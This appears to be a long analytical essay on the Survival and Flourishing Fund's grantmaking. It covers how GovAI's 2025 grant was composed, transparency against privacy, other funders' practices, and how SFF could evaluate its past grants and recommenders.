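The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) received a recommendation of $756,000 in 2025. The Main Track contributed nothing, the Freedom Track $7,000, the Fairness Track $318,000 and the Synthetic Mean Recommender $431,000. GovAI's row also lists a Speculation Grant of $60,000 and a Matching Pledge of $696,000.

Those last two amounts add up to the whole recommendation, so any new money GovAI got from the round had a matching condition. Under SFF's matching rules, an applicant's baseline request comes first, as an ordinary grant, so GovAI's baseline must have been $60,000 or less.

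All three members of the Fairness Track, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Bálint Gyevnár and Irene Solaiman, gave their names. GovAI got 18% of the money the track directed, so at least one of them must have ranked it highly. The row doesn't show which of them did, or whether all three agreed.

The Main Track's zero is harder to interpret. Its members may have left GovAI to the other panels, or a conflict of interest may have stopped some of them from funding it.

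The Synthetic Mean Recommender's $431,000 doesn't show whether GovAI was a respectable middling choice for the whole panel or the favourite of a few people whom most of their colleagues disagreed with. It draws on the average of everyone's curves, and that average is 2 whether all twelve recommenders value the next dollar at 2 or three value it at 8 and the other nine at zero. Publishing the twelve curves, even without names, would show which was true.

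The size of the matching boost is also unknown, though at GovAI's rate of 0.25x it may have been large. SFF doesn't publish the amounts from the first run of the simulation, so outsiders can't work out what GovAI would have received without a pledge. The row also doesn't show whether Tallinn adjusted the amount, or whether the $60,000 carried a matching condition, as some Speculation Grants did that year.

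An outsider can therefore work out the terms of the grant quite well, and which panels paid for it, but not what anyone thought of GovAI's work.

### What rejected applicants hear

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tells every applicant the outcome once it has announced the round. It then gives feedback only to those it recommended. SFF also declines to advise people on whether their project would suit a round, and refers them to its lists of past recommendations.

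A rejected applicant can't tell whether nobody read past the first page, the panel considered the project harmful, or the money ran out just before reaching it. The applicant should rewrite the opening in the first case, reconsider the project in the second, and apply again in the third. SFF's standard advice to reapply suits the third case but could waste a year in the second.

SFF could use the numbers already in the app to tell applicants whether any recommender's curve had come close to the cut-off, without writing any reasons. But a discouraging answer might provoke an argument that nobody at SFF has time for.

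### The case for publishing more

Mowshowitz argued after the 2021 round that hiding how the process works favours insiders, because they find out anyway. SFF has since published long lists of questions and answers, so applicants can now learn the basic rules without knowing anybody. But the rules still change in ways that outsiders can't follow. *SFF is very suboptimal* describes confusing new eligibility policies in 2026, some of which aimed to keep "advocacy" projects from taking a large share of the money. It criticises the policies for wasting recommenders' time and leaving several groups unsure whether they qualified. An unclear eligibility rule seems worse than an unpublished score, because an applicant may spend days on a long form before discovering that the project doesn't qualify. SFC's reply corrected the essay on several points about the software and the workload, but didn't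 address the complaint about eligibility.

Publishing more would also help other donors. If twelve recommenders each work the expected 30 hours, a round produces 360 hours of research, but donors outside the round see mainly a table of amounts. SFF also publishes lists of further funding opportunities, as it did after the 2024 and 2025 rounds, and it may show applications to other funders who might be interested. Neither helps a donor with $5,000 understand why a group is good.

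*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* makes this argument against Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and shows the public only a few examples of its grants. A Longview grantmaker replied by offering more information to people seriously considering giving over $100,000 to AI safety, and to their close advisers. The reviewer answered that most of the information must be harmless, and that many people who will one day advise a rich friend don't know it yet. They can't ask for the information in advance, so they have little basis for recommending Longview when the time comes. The same reasoning applies to SFF's notes.

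Recommenders also make mistakes. The recommender whose curves all reached zero by $1.7 million raised some of them only because a colleague could see the curves and objected. A more widespread error may involve Matching Pledges, which require recommenders to set extra parameters. SFF explained the details only at the very end of the process, and *SFF is very suboptimal* suggests that several recommenders probably left the default values in place. This is one participant's guess. SFF could easily check it, since the app records every edit, but outsiders can't.

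Publishing reasons also lets an applicant answer them. In 2021, Mowshowitz complained that the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) had calculated the yearly chance of nuclear war by averaging a range of estimates, without allowing for the decades in which no such war had happened. For example, if one expert says 3% a year and another says 0.1%, the average is 1.55%. But 76 years without a nuclear war would have only a 10% chance of happening if the first expert were right, and a 93% chance if the second were. Someone who initially trusted both experts equally should therefore lower their estimate to about 0.4%.

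ALLFED replied publicly that the study it relied on had already made this kind of correction, and that making it again would count the same evidence twice. It added that one of its co-authors had built a separate model with the correction and got similar results. Readers could see both sides. An applicant who loses a grant because of a similar remark in a recommender's private notes never learns of the remark, so they can't answer it.

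### The case for privacy

Some critics think SFF is too open. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* lists being able to make grants and reason in private as an advantage of foundations. Privacy encourages candour. A recommender who expects the applicant to read the notes will be more reluctant to write that its director is unreliable, which the other recommenders need to know.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund promises not to share applicants' materials or its evaluations of them beyond its advisers, evaluators and interested funders without permission. Sometimes confidential information is the main reason to support a grant. In *The Big Nonprofits Post*, Mowshowitz (2024) recommends the Effective Institutions Project, which advises decision-makers, largely because of information he had agreed to keep confidential. He says it confirmed that the group had helped to improve safety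 practices at a major AI company. A year later, his three-person track gave the project $356,000. If the grant rested partly on the same information, the track could not have explained it honestly in public, and a vague explanation would not have been very useful.

Published opinions may also have more influence than they deserve. In his guide for 2025, Mowshowitz urges donors to rely on what they know personally, partly to avoid information cascades, in which people copy earlier choices and each copy looks like new evidence. He is writing about donors in general, but a detailed endorsement from SFF could easily start such a cascade. A large grant can start one too, and a donor who sees only that Tallinn gave $1 million is less likely to spot a bad reason for the grant than a donor who can read the reasoning.

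Donors may also avoid grants they would have to defend. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* says Moskovitz has ruled out some areas that his own grantmakers might support, including policy groups willing to work with the American right. The reviewer thinks it is fair for a donor to decline grants he doesn't want to defend. If SFF published its recommenders' reasons, Tallinn would have more to defend, including arguments he had never accepted. He might then remove some controversial grants, defeating much of the purpose of letting one enthusiastic recommender fund an unpopular project.

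Secrecy also makes the process harder to game. Mowshowitz favours openness, but he granted in 2021 that applicants might be more honest if they didn't know which tactics worked. In 2026 he worried that his public role at Lightcone Commons could damage his "epistemic environment", meaning that people who want money might stop telling him the truth. He adds that this hasn't happened during his rounds at SFF, where he has always used his own name. His experience suggests that anonymity is less necessary than it might seem, although he was already a well-known writer whom many people had reasons to flatter.

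These arguments are strong for raw notes and confidential plans, but rather weak for most other items in the inventory. SFF could explain its simulation rule and publish its eligibility policies when it adopts them without revealing any applicant's secrets. It also asks applicants on the form how much of their information it may share, so it could publish reasons for those who consent. The funder's curves for the recommenders are a harder case, because publishing them would amount to rating a dozen people by name, and some might refuse to serve again.

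### What other funders publish

The Long-Term Future Fund showed in April 2019 how much a funder can explain about its grants. It recommended $923,150 in grants, and for each one, the member most excited about it wrote a summary of the reasons. One grant paid for copies of the novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* for participants in mathematics olympiads. The writer considered separately how the book affects its readers, whether these students were the right readers, and whether the team could deliver. The writer thought the third was the weakest part of the case, having never met the organiser.

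Other entries were just as frank. The fund supported a student's research on measuring an AI system's side effects, although the member who recommended it thought such work would probably make little progress on the central problems. The member said they had relied on other researchers' enthusiasm. The explanations also included an apology that the true reasons were often harder to follow than those easiest to defend.

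SFF's 2025 round was 37 times as large and included no paragraph of this kind. One excuse is that several people may have funded an S-process grant for different reasons, so it has no single rationale. The Long-Term Future Fund solved the same problem by having the member most in favor of a grant write the explanation. If SFF's recommenders spent half an hour on each of the 88 entries, this would take 44 hours in total, or a little under four hours per person. That would be a burden on people who already work more than their 30 hours, but a small one for a $34 million round.

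However, the fund wrote reasons only for the grants it made, so rejected applicants did not benefit from the practice. In the discussion of *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 Grant Recommendations* (2023), a small donor thanks the fund for showing how it made its decisions, but an applicant reports having sent two emails in four months without getting a reply.

By 2026 the fund was sharing its recent applications with the donors and evaluators on *Lightcone Commons*, where funders can read all applications and nearly all evaluations before committing money. Evaluators choose who sees their work, and Habryka expects more of them to restrict access if the number of funders grows or the information is sensitive. The platform asks new funders to have a substantial chance of giving at least $50,000 in the coming round. Like Longview, it shares the reasoning behind grants with potential large donors,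 while the public sees only the results.

Coefficient Giving, which has directed over a billion dollars of Moskovitz's money, lists many of its grants on its funds' pages. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* praises its transparency and asks it to also list the projects its staff would like to fund but can't because Moskovitz objects. Other donors could then fund them. SFF's lists of further opportunities come close to this, but they don't reveal what Tallinn himself turned down.

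### How far Mowshowitz's guides fill the gap

Mowshowitz's guides for 2024 and 2025 give donors much of the information that SFF's tables leave out. For each group, he describes its focus, names its leader and estimates how much money it could use. An estimate of "low" means that less than about $250,000 would probably cover the group's needs, and "high" means that it could probably use more than $2 million. He also states how confident he is in the recommendation and usually explains why. For instance, he backed the AI Futures Project partly because its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked most of his wealth to speak freely about OpenAI, his former employer.

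Mowshowitz's entries include some criticism of groups he recommends. In 2024 he liked only one of the three programmes run by Convergence Analysis, a research group, and said he had worried that the AI Policy Institute's early polls used slanted wording. His 2025 guide leaves out any organisation that he considers a poor use of further money, that he thinks his full opinion would hurt, or that asks to be removed.

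Readers therefore can't conclude that Mowshowitz thought poorly of a group he left out. Most of SFF's applicants weren't on the 2024 list, and he warned that he would have included some of the missing groups with more time. The 2025 guide doesn't reveal who was rejected either, because it mixes applicants from two rounds with groups that never applied. His account of the 2021 round was blunter, and ALLFED's reply shows what readers gained from that.

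Readers also can't work out Mowshowitz's curves from his guides, because he rates groups for donors outside SFF. He says that organisations that pass money on to others were clearly wrong choices within SFF but reasonable ones for a small donor with little time. He is also only one of twelve recommenders. His guides may help explain the Freedom Track's grants, but to understand why the Fairness Track gave GovAI $318,000, a reader would need to hear from Kasirzadeh, Gyevnár or Solaiman.

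## Whether the process learns from earlier rounds

SFF has run grant rounds since 2019, long enough to learn which grants worked, which advisers judged well and which of its own rules lead to good decisions. It seems to have learned most about its rules. It collects little information itself about how grants turned out or how well advisers judged, and depends on what applicants, recommenders and Tallinn happen to know.

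### After the money arrives

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it generally "does not track grantee activity after a grant". Whoever sends the money may ask for reports, but SFF doesn't describe any step for passing them on to the next panel.

An organisation that wants more money has to apply again, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund warns that earlier funding doesn't guarantee another recommendation. Panels learn about earlier results mainly from the new application, which the applicant writes. Applicants have a strong incentive to describe their successes at length and their failures briefly, and a recommender with nine minutes can rarely check what they say.

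More than half of the 2024 recipients got nothing in 2025. Some may have failed, and others may have done so well that they no longer needed SFF, but nobody is responsible for finding out what happened to groups that don't return. *SFF is very suboptimal* says that nobody is responsible for following returning applicants from year to year either. It also says that most recommenders have never done grantmaking before and lack information that professional grantmakers have about many organisations.

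Returning recommenders make up for some of this. Mowshowitz thought very highly of the AI Futures Project in 2024, before he had tried the tabletop exercise it runs. He later took part in several, saw *AI 2027* reach the American vice-president, and became even more confident in the group. SFF's recommendation for it roughly quadrupled between 2024 and 2025. The panel probably did respond to a success here, but nobody needed a tracking system to notice such a public one, and failures usually get less attention. Memories also go out of date, and Mowshowitz has somewhat less confidence in groups that he last investigated in 2024 and hasn't heard about since.

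### One applicant's path

It is hard to infer a verdict from repeated grants. One example is Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside an AI system during training.

| Date | Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Four advisers at Manifund | $143,200 |
| Before the 2025 round | SFF | $500,000 |
| 2025 round | SFF | $276,000, including a $206,000 Matching Pledge |
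| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to the group that Timaeus joined | $160 million |

Manifund gives experts, called regrantors, their own budgets for small, fast grants and publishes their reasons. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Jesse Hoogland, a founder of Timaeus, so he knew more about the team than an ordinary donor could. Richardson (2025), in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, quotes Hoogland as saying that Manifund's money let the team start months earlier. Hoogland was also fairly sure that Manifund's public support had helped Timaeus get money from SFF later. If so, SFF's recommenders learned about Timaeus partly from another funder's published comments. SFF's own tables don't give later funders such comments.

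SFF's 2025 recommendation for Timaeus was a little over half of the earlier one. By then Timaeus and its collaborators had published numerous papers, held a conference and given talks at three leading AI companies, so a lack of results probably doesn't explain the drop. A different panel may have valued the work less, or expected other donors to pay. Most of the money came from the Freedom Track ($195,000), with $80,000 from the Main Track.

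Timaeus then merged into Resolution, a new nonprofit. According to FutureSearch, a company that makes forecasts with AI, researchers from Timaeus and the British government's AI Security Institute founded Resolution, which aims to have 40–80 staff within two years. The $160 million grant, reported by Manifund, is more than 200 times what SFF had recommended for Timaeus in the two rounds above.

This is a good sign for SFF's early support, but it is another funder's opinion, and nobody yet knows whether the research will make very capable AI safer. Richardson also thinks that Timaeus would probably have raised its later funding without Manifund's grant, and the same may be true of SFF's. When several early funders claim a success like this one, they count the same achievement several times.

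In an appeal for donations, Manifund (2026) argues that because its giving is hits-based, a few successes can prove the value of its programme. One enormous success can make up for many failures, but a donor also needs to know what the whole programme cost and how much of the success would have happened anyway.

### How Tallinn judges recommenders

SFF acts on its judgement of a recommender mainly through the curve Tallinn sets for that person. He can draw on the current round's notes and discussions, and on what he remembers of earlier rounds. The curves change how much money each recommender directs that year, and his opinion can also affect whom SFF invites back. The Freedom Track grew in 2025, possibly because he had learned to trust its returning members.

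But he has to draw the curves before the new grants have achieved anything, so he mostly judges how well recommenders reason and how hard they work. *SFF is very suboptimal* says that a recommender's final budget is indirectly correlated with the time they put in. Judging new recommenders this way is reasonable, but it can reward a diligent one with poor taste. And if a recommender serves only once, results three years later can't change their share.

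Even if Tallinn kept every curve, he couldn't easily score them afterwards. A first-dollar value of 7 has no unit, and a group's failure doesn't prove that 7 was too high. A forecast is easier to score. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) ran a pilot in which reviewers of science proposals predicted outcomes in numbers. FAS's *Predicting Progress* notes that programme officers can later compare such predictions with what happened, which gives reviewers a reason to become more accurate.

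SFF's recommenders could do the same for the ten groups they most want to fund. Suppose one recommender gives a group an 80% chance of publishing a working safety test within two years, and another gives it 30%. If the group doesn't publish one, a common scoring rule squares each error, giving penalties of 0.64 and 0.09. One forecast is little evidence of anybody's judgement, but 50 would start to be useful. Recommenders might well be good at predicting publications and bad at knowing which ones matter, so Tallinn would still need to judge that separately.

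### Rewarding agreement with the next panel

Speculators face a more formal test, because the next panel's curves determine what their impact futures are worth. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says openly that a Speculator who wants a larger budget should make grants that the next panel will value highly.

For example, suppose Carol and Dan each make ten grants of $50,000. Carol chooses groups that most recommenders know, and the panel values nine of her grants at 80 cents per dollar and one at 20 cents. Dan chooses unfamiliar groups, and the panel values four of his at 80 cents and six at 20 cents. Three years later, two of Carol's grants and four of Dan's have clearly succeeded. If Tallinn returns the $1 million they spent, these are their new budgets under different rules:

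| Settlement rule | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| The next panel's opinion | $627,000 | $373,000 |
| Successes after three years | $333,000 | $667,000 |
| Half by each rule | $480,000 | $520,000 |

The panel's opinion is most likely to differ from the eventual result when the work is slow, because the panel settles the grant before there are results to see. The two can also differ when a Speculator knows something in confidence, or when a project is hard to explain in an application. A mistake that Speculators and recommenders share is worse, because the settlement then rewards Speculators for making it. If both overrate a fashionable kind of policy paper, Speculators who fund such papers will gain budget every year.

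The two should be closer for an applicant with a long record, because a panel can look at earlier results before it values the new grant. A specialist on the panel would also bring them closer.

SFF compares impact futures to stock futures, which settle at a share price. A share price is an opinion, as is the recommenders' valuation of a Speculator's grant, but shareholders can eventually collect dividends, so investors have a reason to care how the company does. The Speculator's grant settles only once, and the recommenders who valued it gain nothing if a later panel agrees with them.

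Settling half of each grant three years later, as in the last row of the table, would lengthen the chain. But Dan would have only $187,000 in the meantime, and somebody would have to find out which grants had succeeded.

Manifund chooses its regrantors for their good taste in projects and people. Manifund (2025) compares their budgets to retroactive funding for past good work, and to a prediction market that gives accurate forecasters more influence. The second comparison is generous, because a prediction market measures accuracy, while Manifund relies mostly on reputation. Manifund does have some direct experience of its regrantors, though, since many of the 2025 group had earlier received grants through it.

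### What SFF has changed since 2019

SFF has changed its rules often, and several of the changes match faults that people had noticed.

| Change | Fault it could answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Speculation Grants, 2022 | Slow payments and many weak applications | Faster money, and better applications by 2024 |
| One form for a Speculation Grant and the round, after 2023 | Applicants had to file an extra form for urgent money | SFF considers every applicant for a Speculation Grant |
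| Curves with several segments, by 2024 | Straight lines rewarded large requests | A smaller reward for asking for more |
| Freedom and Fairness Tracks, 2024 | Panels gave these values too little weight | Small, isolated groups, then tracks that overlapped in 2025 |
| Matching Pledges, 2025 | Recipients depended on a few donors | New donors for some recipients, and confusion among recommenders |
| Theme rounds, 2026 | Earlier panels rarely funded some causes | Too early to tell |

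The evidence that the process learns from earlier rounds is strongest for the curves, because Mowshowitz publicly described the fault and later used the new format to correct for it. SFF was already planning that change during the 2021 round, so it deserves credit for noticing the problem on its own.

According to Mowshowitz, SFF added the specialised tracks because it worried that the usual process neglected freedom and fairness, but they created a new problem by isolating their members. The theme rounds come closest to an explicit lesson from past results, since SFF says they are for work that may not have found support in earlier rounds. SFF had noticed which causes were missing from its lists of grants, which is much easier than learning whether the grants it made had worked.

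Lack of time has been a complaint since 2021, and SFF hasn't solved the problem despite some attempts. By 2026 recommenders could mark their interest in a proposal and claim it for closer investigation, which should make it easier to divide up the work. Many also read AI summaries, a less expensive substitute for the research assistants Mowshowitz had wanted. *SFF is very suboptimal* argues for shorter applications that recommenders actually read. In its reply, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) said that a shorter form would attract more careless applications. Both could be right, and SFF could test whether shorter applications change recommenders' choices by giving them one-page versions of a random half of the applications.

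The essay also accuses SFF of using untested software and apparently not interviewing its users. SFC replied that it does interview users, and promised to do more interviews and ask recommenders for feedback as the 2026 round ended. The essay's author had predicted that at least three of the other five Main Track recommenders would call the experience negative overall, which SFC could check.

SFF also has fewer chances to test new rules than it used to. It reports holding two general rounds a year from 2020 to 2023, but only one a year in 2024 and 2025. Each test now also has more money at stake.

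In the second half of 2023, Tallinn funded both an SFF round and Lightspeed Grants, which used its own process. The grants are now about three years old, so a reviewer could start to compare how the two sets turned out.

### Why success is hard to see

SFF's main aim is to prevent a catastrophe, and a prevented catastrophe looks the same as one that was never going to happen. Suppose all of SFF's grants together reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade from 10% to 9%. That would be an extraordinary return on $152 million, but the chance of a safe decade would rise only from 90% to 91%. Tallinn could therefore learn almost nothing from a safe decade about whether his money had helped.

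Recommenders are also hard to compare because great successes are rare. Suppose an ordinary recommender's grants each have a 2% chance of great success, and an excellent recommender's each have a 4% chance. After 20 grants, the ordinary recommender has a 33% chance of at least one great success, and the excellent one has a 56% chance.

A funder can look at nearer results instead. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* describes a tool that estimates how likely a group is to reach a stated goal with and without a donation, allowing for how other funders might react. Its questions for AI safety groups include these about SFF recipients:

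| Group | What would count as success | What would not count |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Two official citations of its new work | Citations of *AI 2027*, which came out too early |
| Palisade Research | Two congressional or agency documents that cite new findings | Citations of its earlier, well-known experiments |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Two government citations of journalism it supported | Citations by think tanks or other media |
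| AI Safety Camp | Two cases of outsiders building on or funding its projects | Passing citations, or use by a co-author |

These goals are easy to check but hard to meet. FutureSearch lowered many of its estimates slightly because governments and AI companies rarely give outside groups formal credit. It believes many of these governments and companies already use tools from Transluce, a research nonprofit, without saying so publicly. A group could therefore influence a government and still miss its goal. If SFF paid for citations, it would also encourage groups to chase them.

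The right test depends on the kind of work. For SecureDNA, a reviewer could count the companies that use its screening. For a training programme, the reviewer could check how many participants were working on AI safety two years later, and compare them with applicants who had narrowly missed a place. These numbers could help identify projects that had made little progress, though they wouldn't show that anyone had prevented a disaster.

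### Paying for success afterwards

Another approach is retroactive funding, in which a donor rewards work after it has succeeded. The donor doesn't have to predict as much, and people who expect a large reward have a reason to try difficult projects. Mowshowitz supports the idea because funders move on once a group has enough money for its plans, so charities get little for an outsized success. But he reports that enthusiasm for doing this at the necessary scale "has overall been quite poor".

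Recommenders in the S-process estimate the value of giving a group additional money, so past success matters only as evidence about future work. Mowshowitz considers the AI Futures Project a very strong case for a retroactive reward, but he wrote in his 2025 guide that it needs no more money for now. A recommender who considered only the value of additional money would therefore draw a curve close to zero for the project, even though it is one of the most successful groups on the list.

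The payments must be large because most ambitious projects fail. If a project costs $100,000 and has a 5% chance of success, a backer who gets paid only for success needs $2 million to break even. That is almost as much as SFF's largest recommendation in 2025. Someone also has to fund the project until the result is clear, and the promise of payment motivates only people who believe it before they start.

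Donors who expect very capable AI to arrive soon have another reason to hesitate to reward finished work, since a dollar spent on it can't pay for unfinished work. Mowshowitz has urged donors to spend faster for that reason. A smaller way of rewarding past work may suit them better. Mowshowitz suggests giving people who have done exceptional work more freedom in their next project, without making them prove its cost-effectiveness again every year.

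SFF could try retroactive funding by setting aside about $3.2 million for work that ended at least three years earlier. That is 5% of the $63.64 million it expects to pay out from the 2026 Main Round. The money would cover only one or two rewards of the size in the example, but the panel would have to find out what had happened to old projects. SFF's rules already allow it to share applications with other funders who are "retroactively evaluating your work".

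### An outside review of another fund

One of the few independent attempts to find out what became of such grants is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021). It covers grants the fund made in November 2018 and April 2019, which had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each recipient, followed up on some, and compared the results with expectations. Sempere left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

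| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations. Sempere couldn't judge six others, so the true figure could be as high as 74%. Those six received 36% of the money, more than any other group in the table. At first Sempere took silence as a sign of failure, but some of these recipients had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

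Sempere was a little disappointed by the success rate, but thought it might show that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. A count of successes isn't enough to judge that, because one grant may have done more good than the other 22 combined. Applicants who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better than others. This supports considering track records, though a funder who relied on them entirely would never fund beginners.

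Two published examples show how much such a review can establish. The fund gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, though it remained unknown whether the viewers became researchers or donors. The fund also gave $50,000 to a community centre in Moscow, whose organiser reported that the grant had kept it running until 2020. Sempere rated this grant as successful as expected but had to rely largely on the organiser's own account.

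Sempere kept the full review private because a harsh verdict could hurt someone who had taken a sensible risk, and a mistaken one would be worse. Some of the fund's members read it and found it at least somewhat useful. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had already done something similar.

Asking recipients for updates takes less effort. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* reports on the recipients of a separate grant programme run by Scott Alexander. One entry, about a researcher who studies gender equality around the world, mentions visiting posts at three universities, advice to the World Bank and a TED talk. An update like this shows that the recipient has been busy and influential, but not how much the grant contributed.

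### What a review of SFF would need

SFF already has much of what a reviewer would want, including the applications, the recommenders' notes and every edit to their curves. A reviewer could compare what each group promised with what it did, and see which recommenders had expected it to do well. The reviewer should score the results before learning who backed each project, and ask recipients about unpublished work so that a project isn't judged a failure just because nothing was published.

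The sample should include rejected applicants so that the review can find missed opportunities as well as wasted grants. The review should also record who else funded each group, since SFF can take little credit for work that another donor would have paid for in full.

The 2024 round would be a reasonable one to review first, because its recipients have had about two years to use their grants. If a reviewer spent five hours on each of the 80 recipients at $150 an hour, the review would cost $60,000, or 0.3% of the money recommended. Including rejected applicants would add to that, but even a review costing three times as much would cost less than the average grant.

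With so few grants, the review could detect only large differences. The 2025 list, for example, has 46 entries that got at least 90% of their recommendation from one panel and 42 that had broader support. A reviewer could compare the two groups' success rates to test SFF's reliance on a single enthusiastic recommender, but chance could easily explain a gap of less than about 20 percentage points. To learn much, SFF would have to combine several rounds and give extra attention to the few largest successes.

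SFC's reply to *SFF is very suboptimal* doesn't address the complaint that nobody follows applicants from year to year. SFF says it doesn't do this tracking because somebody else makes the grants. That explains why SFF has no duty to collect reports, but not why the funder wouldn't want them. SFF does present its changing panels as an advantage, since a project that one panel disliked gets a fresh hearing from the next. Detailed records of past opinions could undermine that.

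Mowshowitz's comments on track records support a better argument against tracking. He says that when funders keep checking track records, groups become less willing to attempt things that will probably fail. Close tracking of every grant could therefore make SFF's giving more cautious, but hits-based giving requires taking risks. Reports would also take up time that recipients could spend on their work.

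SFF could avoid some of this by reviewing a sample of old grants, publishing only the totals, and using the results to judge recommenders and rules rather than to decide anyone's next grant. But Tallinn would still find it hard to forget that a group had wasted its money, and applicants would know that.
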